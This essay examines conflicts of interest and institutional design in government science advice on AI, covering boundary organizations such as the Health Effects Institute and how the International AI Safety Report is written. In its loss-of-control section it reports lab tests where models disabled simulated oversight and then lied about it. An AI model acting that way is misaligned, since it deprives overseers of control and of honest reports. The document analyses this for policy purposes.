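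His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. Personal convictions have less influence on testing than on choosing a report's writers, because other people can repeat a test. His view of the danger could still affect how strict a pass mark he wanted, for the reason Rudner gave. An agency worried about this can publish the pass mark before the test or have someone else set it.

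Christiano also had a conflict between roles. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, and he stepped down when he took the government job. Nobody could credibly test Anthropic's models while helping to choose its directors. But leaving the trust did not address the objection that staff had reportedly raised, which was about his beliefs.

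### Insiders' warnings and the campaign against "doomers"

By 2026 many more people had given public warnings. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing this development. If a government disqualified people for giving public warnings, it would now have to exclude many of those who know the newest models best.

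These employees have a financial interest as well as an intellectual commitment, since they are paid by the companies they want to slow down. Their financial interest probably makes the warning more believable, because slower development could cost them money. A sceptic could answer that leading companies sometimes welcome rules that hold back their rivals.

In September, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, President Trump and his officials attacked people who were worried about AI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Trump likened fears of AI to "Russiagate" and told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that organizations linked to effective altruism belonged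 to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

A memo against effective altruism was also circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that one of Trump's political advisers wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in whether shrimp are conscious. The memo names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member.

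In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. One can reply that the campaign attacks people's affiliations without addressing their evidence. Whether shrimp are conscious, for example, has no bearing on whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Membership of the effective altruism movement also doesn't explain the warnings very well, since Curi and Caputo note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing down.

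Affiliation can matter, however. The field's small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism can influence which questions researchers study, even if it never interferes with their answers. Someone with that concern could find out who paid for a particular study and ask a team with different funding to repeat it. Such a complaint identifies a piece of work, an interest that might have affected it and a way to check. The memo contained no such complaint. Critics of the movement have interests too. One Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company.

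The campaign also complicates the claim that audiences discount advice because of earlier advocacy. Some will discount a researcher because of her associations even if she has never urged a policy, so appointing less outspoken experts would not satisfy them. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which makes the movement an easy partisan target. But the public did not obviously follow the president. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll measured fear of AI, so it cannot show how the campaign affected trust in the researchers.

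### Disclosure, recusal, balance and separation

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Anyone who signs an open letter has already disclosed their position. Financial ties and overlapping posts take more work to disclose, because readers need to know what the person could influence as well as that the tie exists. The British government could publish a page on the Mila contract listing the relationships officials considered and what they did about each. But readers must still decide how far to discount the advice, and a minister's staff have no standard way to do that.

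Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, works well if officials can identify those decisions in advance and there are not too many of them. In 2026 Matt Clifford was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on ambitious research, when he decided to take a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of this on 31 July. In August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI and called his plan to stay on "a clear conflict of interest".

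Clifford resigned on 6 September, four days after the public learned of his new job, but agreed to remain for a two-month transition. McDonald describes stricter limits for that period. Clifford was to stay out of any decision that might influence the AI sector in a way that disproportionately helped Anthropic, and ARIA was not to form partnerships with the company. The agency also had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of these safeguards. The arrangement looks strict enough to work for two months, but a permanent chair who had to withdraw from decisions so often would do little of the job.

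Recusal does even less to address convictions. Bengio could recuse himself from a discussion about LawZero, but he could not recuse himself from discussions of AI risk while chairing a report on it.

Balanced membership works better for convictions, because a colleague who disagrees may notice what a believer overlooks. A parliamentary committee tried something similar in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from the AI Security Institute and government officials. Members of Parliament could compare the accounts while they were fresh.

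Pairing critics with companies is a good way to run a hearing, but an assessment panel needs more than that. The pairing would leave out researchers who think both sides exaggerate what AI can do. Equal numbers would also mislead if the evidence strongly favoured one side. And balance achieves little when one member holds most of the power. Giving a second person a say in choosing the report's writers would do more to address worries about Bengio's views than adding another dozen contributors.

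The most reliable remedy for conflicts between posts is to give the posts to different people. In the Alignment Project, that would bar anyone whose organization intended to apply from advising on the programme. For the report, another institution could employ the writers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology maintained in its 2025 notice that no other organization could make the writers accountable to the chair. Wanting that accountability is reasonable, but officials did not explain why it required his own institute. Many people work for an editor whose employer does not pay them, and a contract with another university could have given Bengio the same authority over the drafts. That arrangement might have been slower, since Mila had already helped produce the earlier reports.

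The more serious problem is that governments might run short of qualified people. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) measured how heavily international organizations rely on the same scientists, using 230,737 papers that these organizations cited between 2015 and 2023. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62% of those cited, accounted for 30% of the cited work. Their prominence seems to have helped them. Among papers closely matched by subject, policy documents cited 50.1% of those by these scientists and 28.1% of those by others, though matching by subject would not remove any difference in quality.

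Influence was less concentrated in data science and AI, where 3.5% of the cited scientists accounted for 30% of the work and the leading scientists were not a close group of co-authors. These figures count citations rather than appointments, and they end before Bengio took up most of his posts. Being cited also demands less of a scientist than chairing a report does. Still, the figures suggest that governments had a fairly wide choice of scientists and could have spread the advisory posts, contracts and grants among more people than they did.

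## Boundary organizations

Even if governments spread advisory posts among more people, those people may all work for a body that one side controls. Pielke wanted committees to act as honest brokers, but he wrote little about whom they should answer to. The political scientist David Guston had suggested an answer several years before Pielke's book came out. He defined a boundary organization as one that answers to both scientists and politicians, and either group can act against it if it serves only the other.

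Jasanoff and others found that advice goes better when scientists and officials negotiate the line between science and policy. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, starts from this finding, but a negotiable line can be pushed too far. He names two risks, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, and describes both as one side unthinkingly copying the other's habits. For example, scientists might settle a disputed measurement by trading votes, or legislators might wait for a study to determine how much a clean river is worth.

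### Guston's three criteria

The fullest early account is by Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. A boundary organization meets three criteria:

1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
2. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
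3. It sits between science and politics and has distinct lines of accountability to each.

A boundary object is something both sides can use for their own purposes without agreeing on everything. Guston's example is a patent. A scientist can use it to prove that she made a discovery first, or to earn money, while a politician can count it as a sign that public research spending is productive. A standardized package is a shared routine that changes how both sides work. For instance, a model contract for joint research lets government laboratories and companies collaborate more often and with less haggling.

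In AI, a trial testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen could be a boundary object, because researchers can cite its result and officials can use it to decide whether a rule applies. The trial would become part of a standardized package if companies routinely ran the same trial before releasing a model and regulators routinely accepted the result.

Boundary objects and standardized packages last only as long as both scientists and politicians choose to use them. Politicians, for example, can stop counting patents at any time. Guston proposed that an organization could keep the two sides negotiating and replace objects that had stopped working.

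The workshop report's simplest example is the American county extension office, which brings agricultural research to farmers. An elected local committee helps the county educator set priorities and can recommend hiring or firing her. The state's agricultural college employs her, so she also answers to its scientists. On the High Plains, where farmers were draining a huge aquifer, county educators helped farmers and scientists build computer models of crops and groundwater. To be both useful and sound, the models needed the farmers' knowledge of their fields and the scientists' knowledge of hydrology.

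### Why two principals may be better than one

Guston borrowed the third criterion from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how a principal delegates a task to an agent. Before hiring, the principal cannot tell how able or how partisan the agent is (hidden information). Afterwards, she cannot see everything the agent does (hidden behaviour). For example, a minister who commissions a study of AI risks may not know that the researcher has already made up his mind, or that he skipped the tedious checks. Principals usually respond by rewarding good work and monitoring the agent.

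A second principal with opposing interests can help with the monitoring by looking for faults that the first would miss or even welcome. Suppose a research body receives $3 million a year from a regulator and $3 million from the regulated industry. Slanting a report towards the industry would earn the body an extra $1 million, but the regulator would withdraw its $3 million if it found out. The body would then lose money on average by slanting the report if the chance of discovery were more than one in three. If the industry were the only funder, the body would not risk losing any funding by doing so.

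Answering to two principals guards a boundary organization against bias only if the principals want different things. If the regulator and the industry would both rather not know about some danger, neither will complain when the organization fails to study it. Each principal must also understand the work well enough to notice bias, or have someone who can.

Guston expects an organization that pleases both principals to be stable. Inside it, scientists and officials go on arguing about the boundary, while outsiders see a settled arrangement. He distinguishes this from what sociologists call boundary-spanning, in which an organization deals with outsiders partly to protect itself from their authority. A boundary organization is supposed to be stable because it submits to the authority of two outside principals.

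### The Health Effects Institute

The best-developed example in the workshop report is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Terry Keating of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recounts its history in the report. In the late 1970s, the EPA and car manufacturers were fighting over emissions standards and the science behind them, including the first studies of carbon monoxide. In 1977, Congress required the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health, and required manufacturers to prove that their products did not. The manufacturers therefore had to produce health research, but the EPA did not trust research from them.

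Charles Powers, a vice president of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, thought the two sides should pay for the research together. They persuaded the leaders of the big car companies, and the institute opened in 1980. It works as follows:

1. The EPA and the manufacturers each contributed about $3 million a year under the original arrangement. They also approve the members of the board.
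2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee. According to slides from the Health Effects Institute, the sponsors have no say in these appointments.
3. The research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, designs a set of projects and invites scientists to apply. Outside experts review the applications, and the board approves the final choice.
4. The institute signs a contract with each team, which gives it some control over the work, and audits the quality of the data along the way.
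5. The review committee writes a critique of the finished study. The institute publishes the critique together with the findings, whether or not the sponsors like them.

Most of these steps address one of two problems in principal-agent theory, hidden information and hidden behaviour. Approving the board helps with hidden information because each sponsor can keep out the other's partisans. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, whom neither side could easily accuse of yielding to pressure. Contracts and audits help with hidden behaviour. So does having a separate committee review the studies, because the people who chose a study have some reason to judge it favourably.

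The institute is famous for balancing the political interests of its two sponsors, a regulator and an industry, but neither sponsor represents science. It answers to scientists, a third party, through its committees, outside reviewers and published critiques.

The institute was slow to produce results. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Air Quality Standards* that in 1986 the institute had 24 manufacturers as sponsors, had completed four projects, and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Two rounds of review and regular audits probably contributed to the delay, as did the budget. It stayed near $6 million for about two decades, largely because the founding agreement had no provision for raising it.

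The academy advised the institute to improve its relations with its sponsors, find new ones outside the car industry and relax its insistence on balanced funding. The last recommendation fits poorly with the theory, which holds that balanced funding keeps the institute honest. Both sides trusted the institute, but that evidently did not ensure that its findings arrived when they were needed.

The institute broadened its board and its sponsorship, and began to reanalyse other researchers' data. Its best-known reanalysis, published in 2000, examined studies that linked fine particles to early death. The 1997 air pollution standards were based on these studies, and industry groups and legislators had questioned them. The institute rechecked the studies while protecting the participants' privacy, and confirmed the original findings, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report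 2025* (2025). This is good evidence for the model, because the institute relied heavily on car makers' money and still upheld research that supported limits on pollution.

The Health Effects Institute's funding has since become less balanced. Its accounts for the year to June 2025 list $2.2 million in core EPA grants, down from $4.3 million the year before, and about $5.3 million from industry. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* still describes its funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry as typically balanced. The EPA also paid $5.1 million under separate contracts for energy research, so it gave more than industry in total. The institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year.

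In September 2025 the EPA awarded the Health Effects Institute $15 million over five years, according to a federal record reproduced on the website HigherGov. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists a comparable award of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The new grant is $3 million a year, about what the agency paid at the start, but inflation has since made that sum worth far less. The institute has survived nonetheless, and in November 2026 it was inviting applications for research funding and planning a conference in Denver for the following April, according to its *Announcements* (2026).

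In the arithmetic above, unequal funding weakens the deterrent against favouring the larger sponsor. If the EPA could withdraw only its $2.2 million core grant, a slant towards industry worth $1 million would be worthwhile unless the chance of discovery exceeded 45%. An equally valuable slant towards the EPA would put the industry's $5.3 million at risk, so a 19% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. The energy contracts probably restore much of the EPA's leverage, and nothing suggests that the institute has slanted anything, but its sponsors should still care about the balance.

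The 2025 award also shows that the same research can suit very different politicians. The grant's goals in the federal record include clean air, restoring American energy dominance, and protecting jobs in the car industry.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment was Congress's own body for analysing highly technical policy problems. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board, and committees led by either party could use its reports. Its staff knew that favouring one party would offend the other, so neutrality was the sensible strategy. They worked out partisan differences study by study and usually produced reports that either party could use. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the office.

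Guston and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to the majority's wish to show fiscal discipline. If that is right, the office kept its neutrality and reputation, and dual accountability worked as intended. But they also say that a successful boundary organization remains stable against external forces, which would include budget cuts.

The theory that a boundary organization survives by pleasing both its principals can be refuted only if there is evidence, apart from its survival, of whether it pleased them. Otherwise, one could explain any closure, including the office's, by saying that the organization must have stopped pleasing one principal and so was no longer a successful boundary organization.

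A body's reputation for fairness should be considered separately from its chances of survival. Answering to two parties seems to have protected the office's reputation. It could not protect the budget, because both parties belonged to the same legislature and whichever had the majority could cut off the money. The Health Effects Institute has two separate sources of money, so it could lose half of its core EPA grant in a year and keep operating. A neutral body may also lack defenders. Reports that are equally useful to both parties give neither a special reason to defend the people who write them, whereas an advocacy group can at least turn to its allies.

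### Telling boundary organizations from their neighbours

Some organizations look like boundary organizations but usually lack dual accountability. A think tank may invite scientists and officials to its seminars, but it answers to its donors and board, and an official who finds its reports useless can only ignore them. An advocacy group answers to supporters who already want the policy it promotes. An auditor checks claims against a standard and reports to whoever ordered the audit, as GAO did for Congress when it examined the Health Effects Institute. An auditor is not supposed to negotiate the questions with the people being audited. A professional society of scientists answers to its members.

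Any of them can do excellent work, and they can become boundary organizations. A think tank would become one if, for example, a government and a scientific academy each gained real power over its board or budget and it began to produce work that both used.

Guston's criteria can be turned into questions about any body that offers to advise governments on AI:

- What does it produce that researchers and officials both use, and what does each group use it for?
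- Has either group changed its routines as a result?
- Who takes part from each side, and whose job is it to mediate?
- What can scientists do if the work is poor, and what can officials do if it is no use to them?
- Could a single government, party or company take control of the body or close it?

The last question goes a little beyond Guston, but the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment is a good reason to ask it.

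### A conference as the seat of consensus

NeurIPS is the leading academic conference on AI, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the field produces plenty of evidence and summarizes it well in the *International AI Safety Report*, but has no process for working through experts' disagreements to reach consensus. The paper proposes that NeurIPS try a year-round working group, a special track for papers that compare experts' opinions or examine conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys before and after.

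The proposal does well on the first question. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models using methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If NeurIPS produced an agreed list of sound evaluations, regulators could use it to interpret the law and researchers could use it to decide what to improve. Companies might then run those evaluations routinely, which would make them a standardized package. Bommasani also suggests working on thresholds, such as the Biden administration's rule that developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Researchers disagree about whether computing power is a reasonable proxy for risk.

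The proposal does worse on participation and accountability. The working group would consist of leading AI researchers and people who study AI policy, with no seats for officials. A regulator could not put a question on the agenda or send back an answer she could not use. Bommasani admires the IPCC, where governments nominate experts and review the summary line by line. Scientists there can veto changes that misstate the science. The plans for NeurIPS include the scientists' role but omit the governments' role.

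A further difficulty is that AI companies have a large presence at NeurIPS and among its leaders, and the conference depends heavily on their money. Bommasani acknowledges this but thinks NeurIPS can manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. That comparison is too optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to a colleague, but a conference whose main funders have an interest in AI regulation has that conflict in every policy discussion it holds.

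Others doubt that AI researchers agree on enough to make the effort worthwhile. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This argument is persuasive for evaluations and thresholds, but less so for extreme risks, which the paper notes are where AI experts disagree most.

By Guston's criteria, NeurIPS would still be a professional society, though it would supply useful boundary objects. It could become more like a boundary organization if regulators submitted questions each year and publicly reported which answers they were able to use.

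### An endowed institute far from the capital

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. Its model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, such as "second-strike capability", in the 1950s. Scott Wallsten, the president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks AI policy has no comparable vocabulary, and points out that people use "AI safety" in at least four senses.

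AI companies would supply most of a $250 million endowment but could never take their money back, and they would have no board seats or veto. The scholars would study how companies and governments behave, so they would not need access to the companies' models. They would work far from Washington and Brussels.

Many of the planned products would make good boundary objects, including a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety policies actually constrain them and accident reports that establish facts both sides can accept. Wallsten also hopes regulators, insurers and purchasing offices will build the institute's concepts into their own procedures, which is what Guston means by a standardized package. For mediation, a senior editor would work with the scholars so that a policy adviser could read their papers directly instead of a simplified summary.

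Accountability is the proposal's weak point. Wallsten cites Guston's view that such institutions must be accountable to both science and policy, but mainly asks that both communities be able to use the institute's work and that neither capture it. The endowment would make the scholars independent of the companies but also of everyone else, so officials who found the research irrelevant could do nothing about it. Wallsten suggests regular reviews by outsiders with no stake in the institute, and says that it should change course or close if it has not informed a single decision after five years. But the trustees would have to act on the reviews, and trustees rarely vote to close their own organization.

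In Guston's terms, the institute is closer to boundary-spanning, since its stability would come from being protected against outside interference. Wallsten has reasons for wanting that protection. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the money had not run out, and bodies that depend on industry funding tend to drift towards consensus. The Office of Technology Assessment also supports his case. But RAND itself weakens it, since, as Wallsten admits, RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight and made serious misjudgements about Vietnam.

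A compromise would keep the endowment but change how the trustees get their posts. A scientific academy and each of the two main parties in the legislature could nominate a third of them for fixed terms. None of these groups could take the money away, but each could replace its own trustees if the institute served it badly.

### Cases chosen for success

The evidence for the theory is thinner than its popularity suggests. Guston and colleagues describe their workshop as a "plausibility probe" rather than a test. They looked for organizations that fitted the criteria and examined five candidates. Two contributors also knew one of these, the Health Effects Institute, well but were not disinterested judges of it. Powers, who co-wrote the report, helped to found the institute, and Keating worked for the agency that pays part of its costs.

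Ten years later, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work*, observed that most of the evidence still came from case studies of single projects in a few rich countries. To widen the range, they studied a programme on farming and tropical forests with sites from the Amazon to Sumatra. This led them to stress much the same things as Guston, including accountability and boundary objects. But they were again studying a successful case, since the programme had won an award for its science.

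A fairer test would start with every advisory body that a set of governments created over, say, twenty years. Researchers would score each one on Guston's criteria without knowing its fate, then find out which bodies lasted and whose work officials used. The failures would be the most informative, because if many of them had also answered to two principals, dual accountability could not explain why the others succeeded.

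### More than two sides

Guston's model has two sides, but most political disputes have more. The Health Effects Institute's founders balanced a regulator against an industry, but people who live beside a motorway also have an interest in the research. The institute now has an advisory council for its work with communities. Its members include a scientist from the Environmental Defense Fund and a co-founder of the local group South Bronx Unite. The council can advise, but the EPA and the industry sponsors choose the board's members by agreement.

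AI policy involves even more parties, including rival developers, companies that use their models, campaigners who disagree with one another, and competing governments. Adding principals makes a boundary organization harder to close, since it can survive losing any one of them, but it also weakens monitoring. If twelve sponsors shared a $6 million budget equally, each would contribute $500,000, so the organization would profit from a slant worth $1 million to it even if one sponsor was certain to discover it and withdraw. Each sponsor might also leave the tedious work of checking to the others.

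Clark and colleagues distinguish between advising one decision maker, such as a minister, and supporting a negotiation among many users. In a negotiation, the parties may bring their own experts and regard everyone else's as partisan. They conclude that these situations need different arrangements, so a design that worked for one American agency may not suit a treaty conference.

Clark Miller, who contributed a study of a UN climate body to Guston's workshop, later objected that the model takes the settled institutions of American politics for granted. Americans broadly know which bodies speak for science and which for government, but negotiating countries may disagree about who counts as an expert and which institution has authority over the subject. An international body on AI would have to deal with that disagreement before anyone could identify its two principals.

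## Credibility, salience and legitimacy in the International AI Safety Report

Dozens of governments receive the *International AI Safety Report*, and their officials could ignore it for quite different reasons. One might doubt the science. Another might accept the science but find nothing that helps with the decision on her desk, or complain that a few rich countries had chosen the questions. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that information is likely to influence decisions only if users find it adequate in all three respects:

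- Credibility is whether users believe that the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
- Salience is whether the information bears on a decision that users face, at the time they face it.
- Legitimacy is whether users think the people who produced the information were fair and respected differing values and interests.

Cash and colleagues start with one scientist advising one decision maker. The scientist mainly has to find out what the decision is. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision maker must also judge which of them to believe. If a second decision maker with different interests joins, both will want to know whose concerns the scientists considered. An international assessment has many scientists and many decision makers, so it faces all three problems at once.

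People on different sides of a boundary often judge the same work differently. State officials may trust a groundwater survey because the state's best geologists carried it out and other experts reviewed it, while landowners dismiss it because the geologists don't know their land. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how those people worked, and whether the organization has been right before.

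Raising one attribute can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but other scientists may suspect political interference. Scientists who work in isolation to avoid that suspicion may answer questions that officials don't have. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had this problem, and the governments it was meant for largely ignored it. Sometimes the attributes rise together, as when scientists from poorer countries join an assessment, contribute missing knowledge and make the process seem fairer.

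The evidence comes from earlier research, workshops with scientists and officials, and case studies of water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose questions for a High Plains groundwater model, such as what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Several water districts in Texas, by contrast, had no such links with scientists. By the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade their voters. In the El Niño case, a forecasting centre for the Pacific islands worked closely with local water managers, while southern Africa relied partly on an institute in New York that struggled as an outsider.

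These comparisons are better evidence than a collection of successes, but the places also differed in other ways. Farmers in southern Africa might have been unable to act on a forecast even if they had trusted it. Cash and colleagues also do not say how much credibility, salience or legitimacy is enough, so their theory is more useful for suggesting why a report failed than for predicting whether the next one will fail.

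### Who writes the report and who can change it

After the 2023 Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report. He and his colleagues released an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK Government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The UK Government says Britain's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat until countries agree on a permanent international home.

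For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel. A team of more than 30 writers sent early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to the panel, senior researchers, civil society organizations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Under the UK Government's original rules for the report, the chair has ultimate responsibility and makes the final decision.

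Each of these arrangements makes the report more acceptable in some respect, usually at a price.

| Arrangement | What it helps | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Governments nominate the panel | Legitimacy, because each country has someone who can object | Credibility with readers who distrust officials |
| The panel gives technical feedback only | Credibility, because no government can strike out a finding | Legitimacy, because a government has no remedy if the writers reject its comments |
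| The chair has the final decision | Salience, because someone can end an argument in time to publish | Legitimacy with readers who distrust the chair's views |
| The writers recommend no policies | Legitimacy, because governments with opposing policies can all take part | Salience, because ministers must work out for themselves what to do |
| Britain commissions the report and hosts the secretariat | Salience, because the writers have staff and money to publish regularly | Legitimacy with countries that see it as a British project |

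British officials took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC, according to the UK Government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. But they left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval of the summary. That procedure is slow and lets governments soften the wording, though a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it.

Many panel members are not independent scientists. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list from July 2025, lists New Zealand's and Canada's science advisers, but also a Sony executive and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. This should bring the report to the attention of people who can use it, but it also gives members some reason to care whether the findings suit their governments.

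The report's writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. Requiring peer review would have excluded much of the field's self-published research. Bommasani reports that the writers judge sources by originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. AI has no standard system for scoring evidence as well established as GRADE in public health, so a reader who doubts the writers' judgement has no independent score to consult.

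The International AI Safety Report ages quickly. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, reports that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. It also reports that the length of task agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so the half-hour figure was likely to be out of date within a year. To keep up, the writers have published shorter updates between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for the risks. Bengio and colleagues followed it in November with an update on safeguards and risk management. These updates help ministers who have to make decisions between editions, but they also give reviewers more drafts to check.

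### How the writers report disagreement

The rules require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to record dissenting views. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control is a hard test of these rules because the chair has publicly warned about the danger. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

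Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios "implausible", while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be as severe as human extinction. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, and they review the evidence on each. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. But the models available at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to other computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that these systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

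This is more useful than just saying that experts disagree, because a minister can see which new findings should change her mind. For example, if models become able to work alone for long periods, one reason for reassurance no longer holds. The treatment is also fair to people who reject the chair's view.

The section gives no probability and does not say how many experts are on each side. "Some experts" could mean a handful or a majority. The IPCC ties standard terms such as "likely" to numerical ranges, so readers know roughly what they mean. A precise number for an unprecedented event might suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but a survey of experts would at least show whether one view belongs to a small minority.

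The International AI Safety Report is more specific about how capable AI might become. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Most sections also list gaps in the evidence, so a research funder can use the report even if a minister finds it inconclusive.

### Whether the choice of subject steers governments

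The report's writers recommend no policies, so they look like science arbiters. But governments asked them a very broad question, and they had to decide which parts of it to answer. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as more speculative dangers. For 2026, after consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and they wanted to complement other work, including the UN scientific panel's.

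The narrower report is probably more useful to a government worried about biological weapons and less useful to one worried about discrimination. Two ministers' forewords to the 2026 edition show how far governments' interests differ. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, hopes that a shared understanding will build trust and help people adopt the technology. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Neither concern is the report's main subject, but both ministers were willing to introduce the report, which suggests that it works well as a boundary object.

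The report gives much less space to the benefits of AI than to the risks. It discusses benefits where they bear on a risk. For example, its section on jobs includes the finding that AI raised productivity by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. A minister who read only this report would learn a lot about the risks of releasing a model, but little about what patients might lose if she delayed the release.

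The focus on risks steers governments' attention, but it is not stealth advocacy, because the International AI Safety Report states that focus at the beginning and acknowledges that AI brings large benefits. It is no more a campaign against AI than a review of a drug's side effects is a campaign against the drug. Governments may still mistake an account of the risks for a full account of AI, especially if they have commissioned nothing comparable on the benefits.

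Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. One heading in the 2026 summary reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". The IISD, a sustainable development institute, said that the report "recommends" layering. This mistake is easy to make, since anyone who wants to reduce a risk will take a statement about what reduces it as advice. But the heading leaves open whether governments should require several safeguards, and who should pay for them.

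The International AI Safety Report comes closer to honest brokering when it discusses trade-offs. For instance, it notes that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure may sacrifice some of the technology's benefits, while allowing it in may increase the danger if safeguards fail. Overall, the report is mainly an arbiter and sometimes a broker, which seems sensible for readers who want to know both how large a risk is and what can be done about it.

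### Losing American support

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed panel nominees from the United States and 29 other countries. The 2026 edition lists nominees from the same 29 countries but none from the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

It is unclear whether the government objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international agreements in general. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. The Commerce Department, whose lawyer had been on the panel the previous summer, gave no public explanation.

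Nothing suggests that the science had become less credible. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton worked on the second edition, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. But the US government's priorities had changed. Bommasani quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the Paris summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. A report about risks has little salience for a government with that attitude, however good the evidence is. This explanation fits the theory of Cash and colleagues, but so would an American complaint that the process was unfair. The US has not stated its reason, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

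The immediate damage was small. Because panel members can only comment, the United States could not block or weaken the report by refusing to sign. Under the IPCC's approval procedure, a reluctant government could have held up the summary indefinitely. But having so little power also makes it easy for a government to leave the panel.

The loss of American backing could matter more in the longer run, since most of the leading AI companies are American and their government is best placed to regulate them. An American official can still cite the report or the studies behind it, but can no longer tell sceptical colleagues that their government helped to produce it and endorsed the result. The report's scientific credibility was enough to get it written and reviewed without American backing, but not enough to make the American government want to use it.

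### How much evidence to wait for

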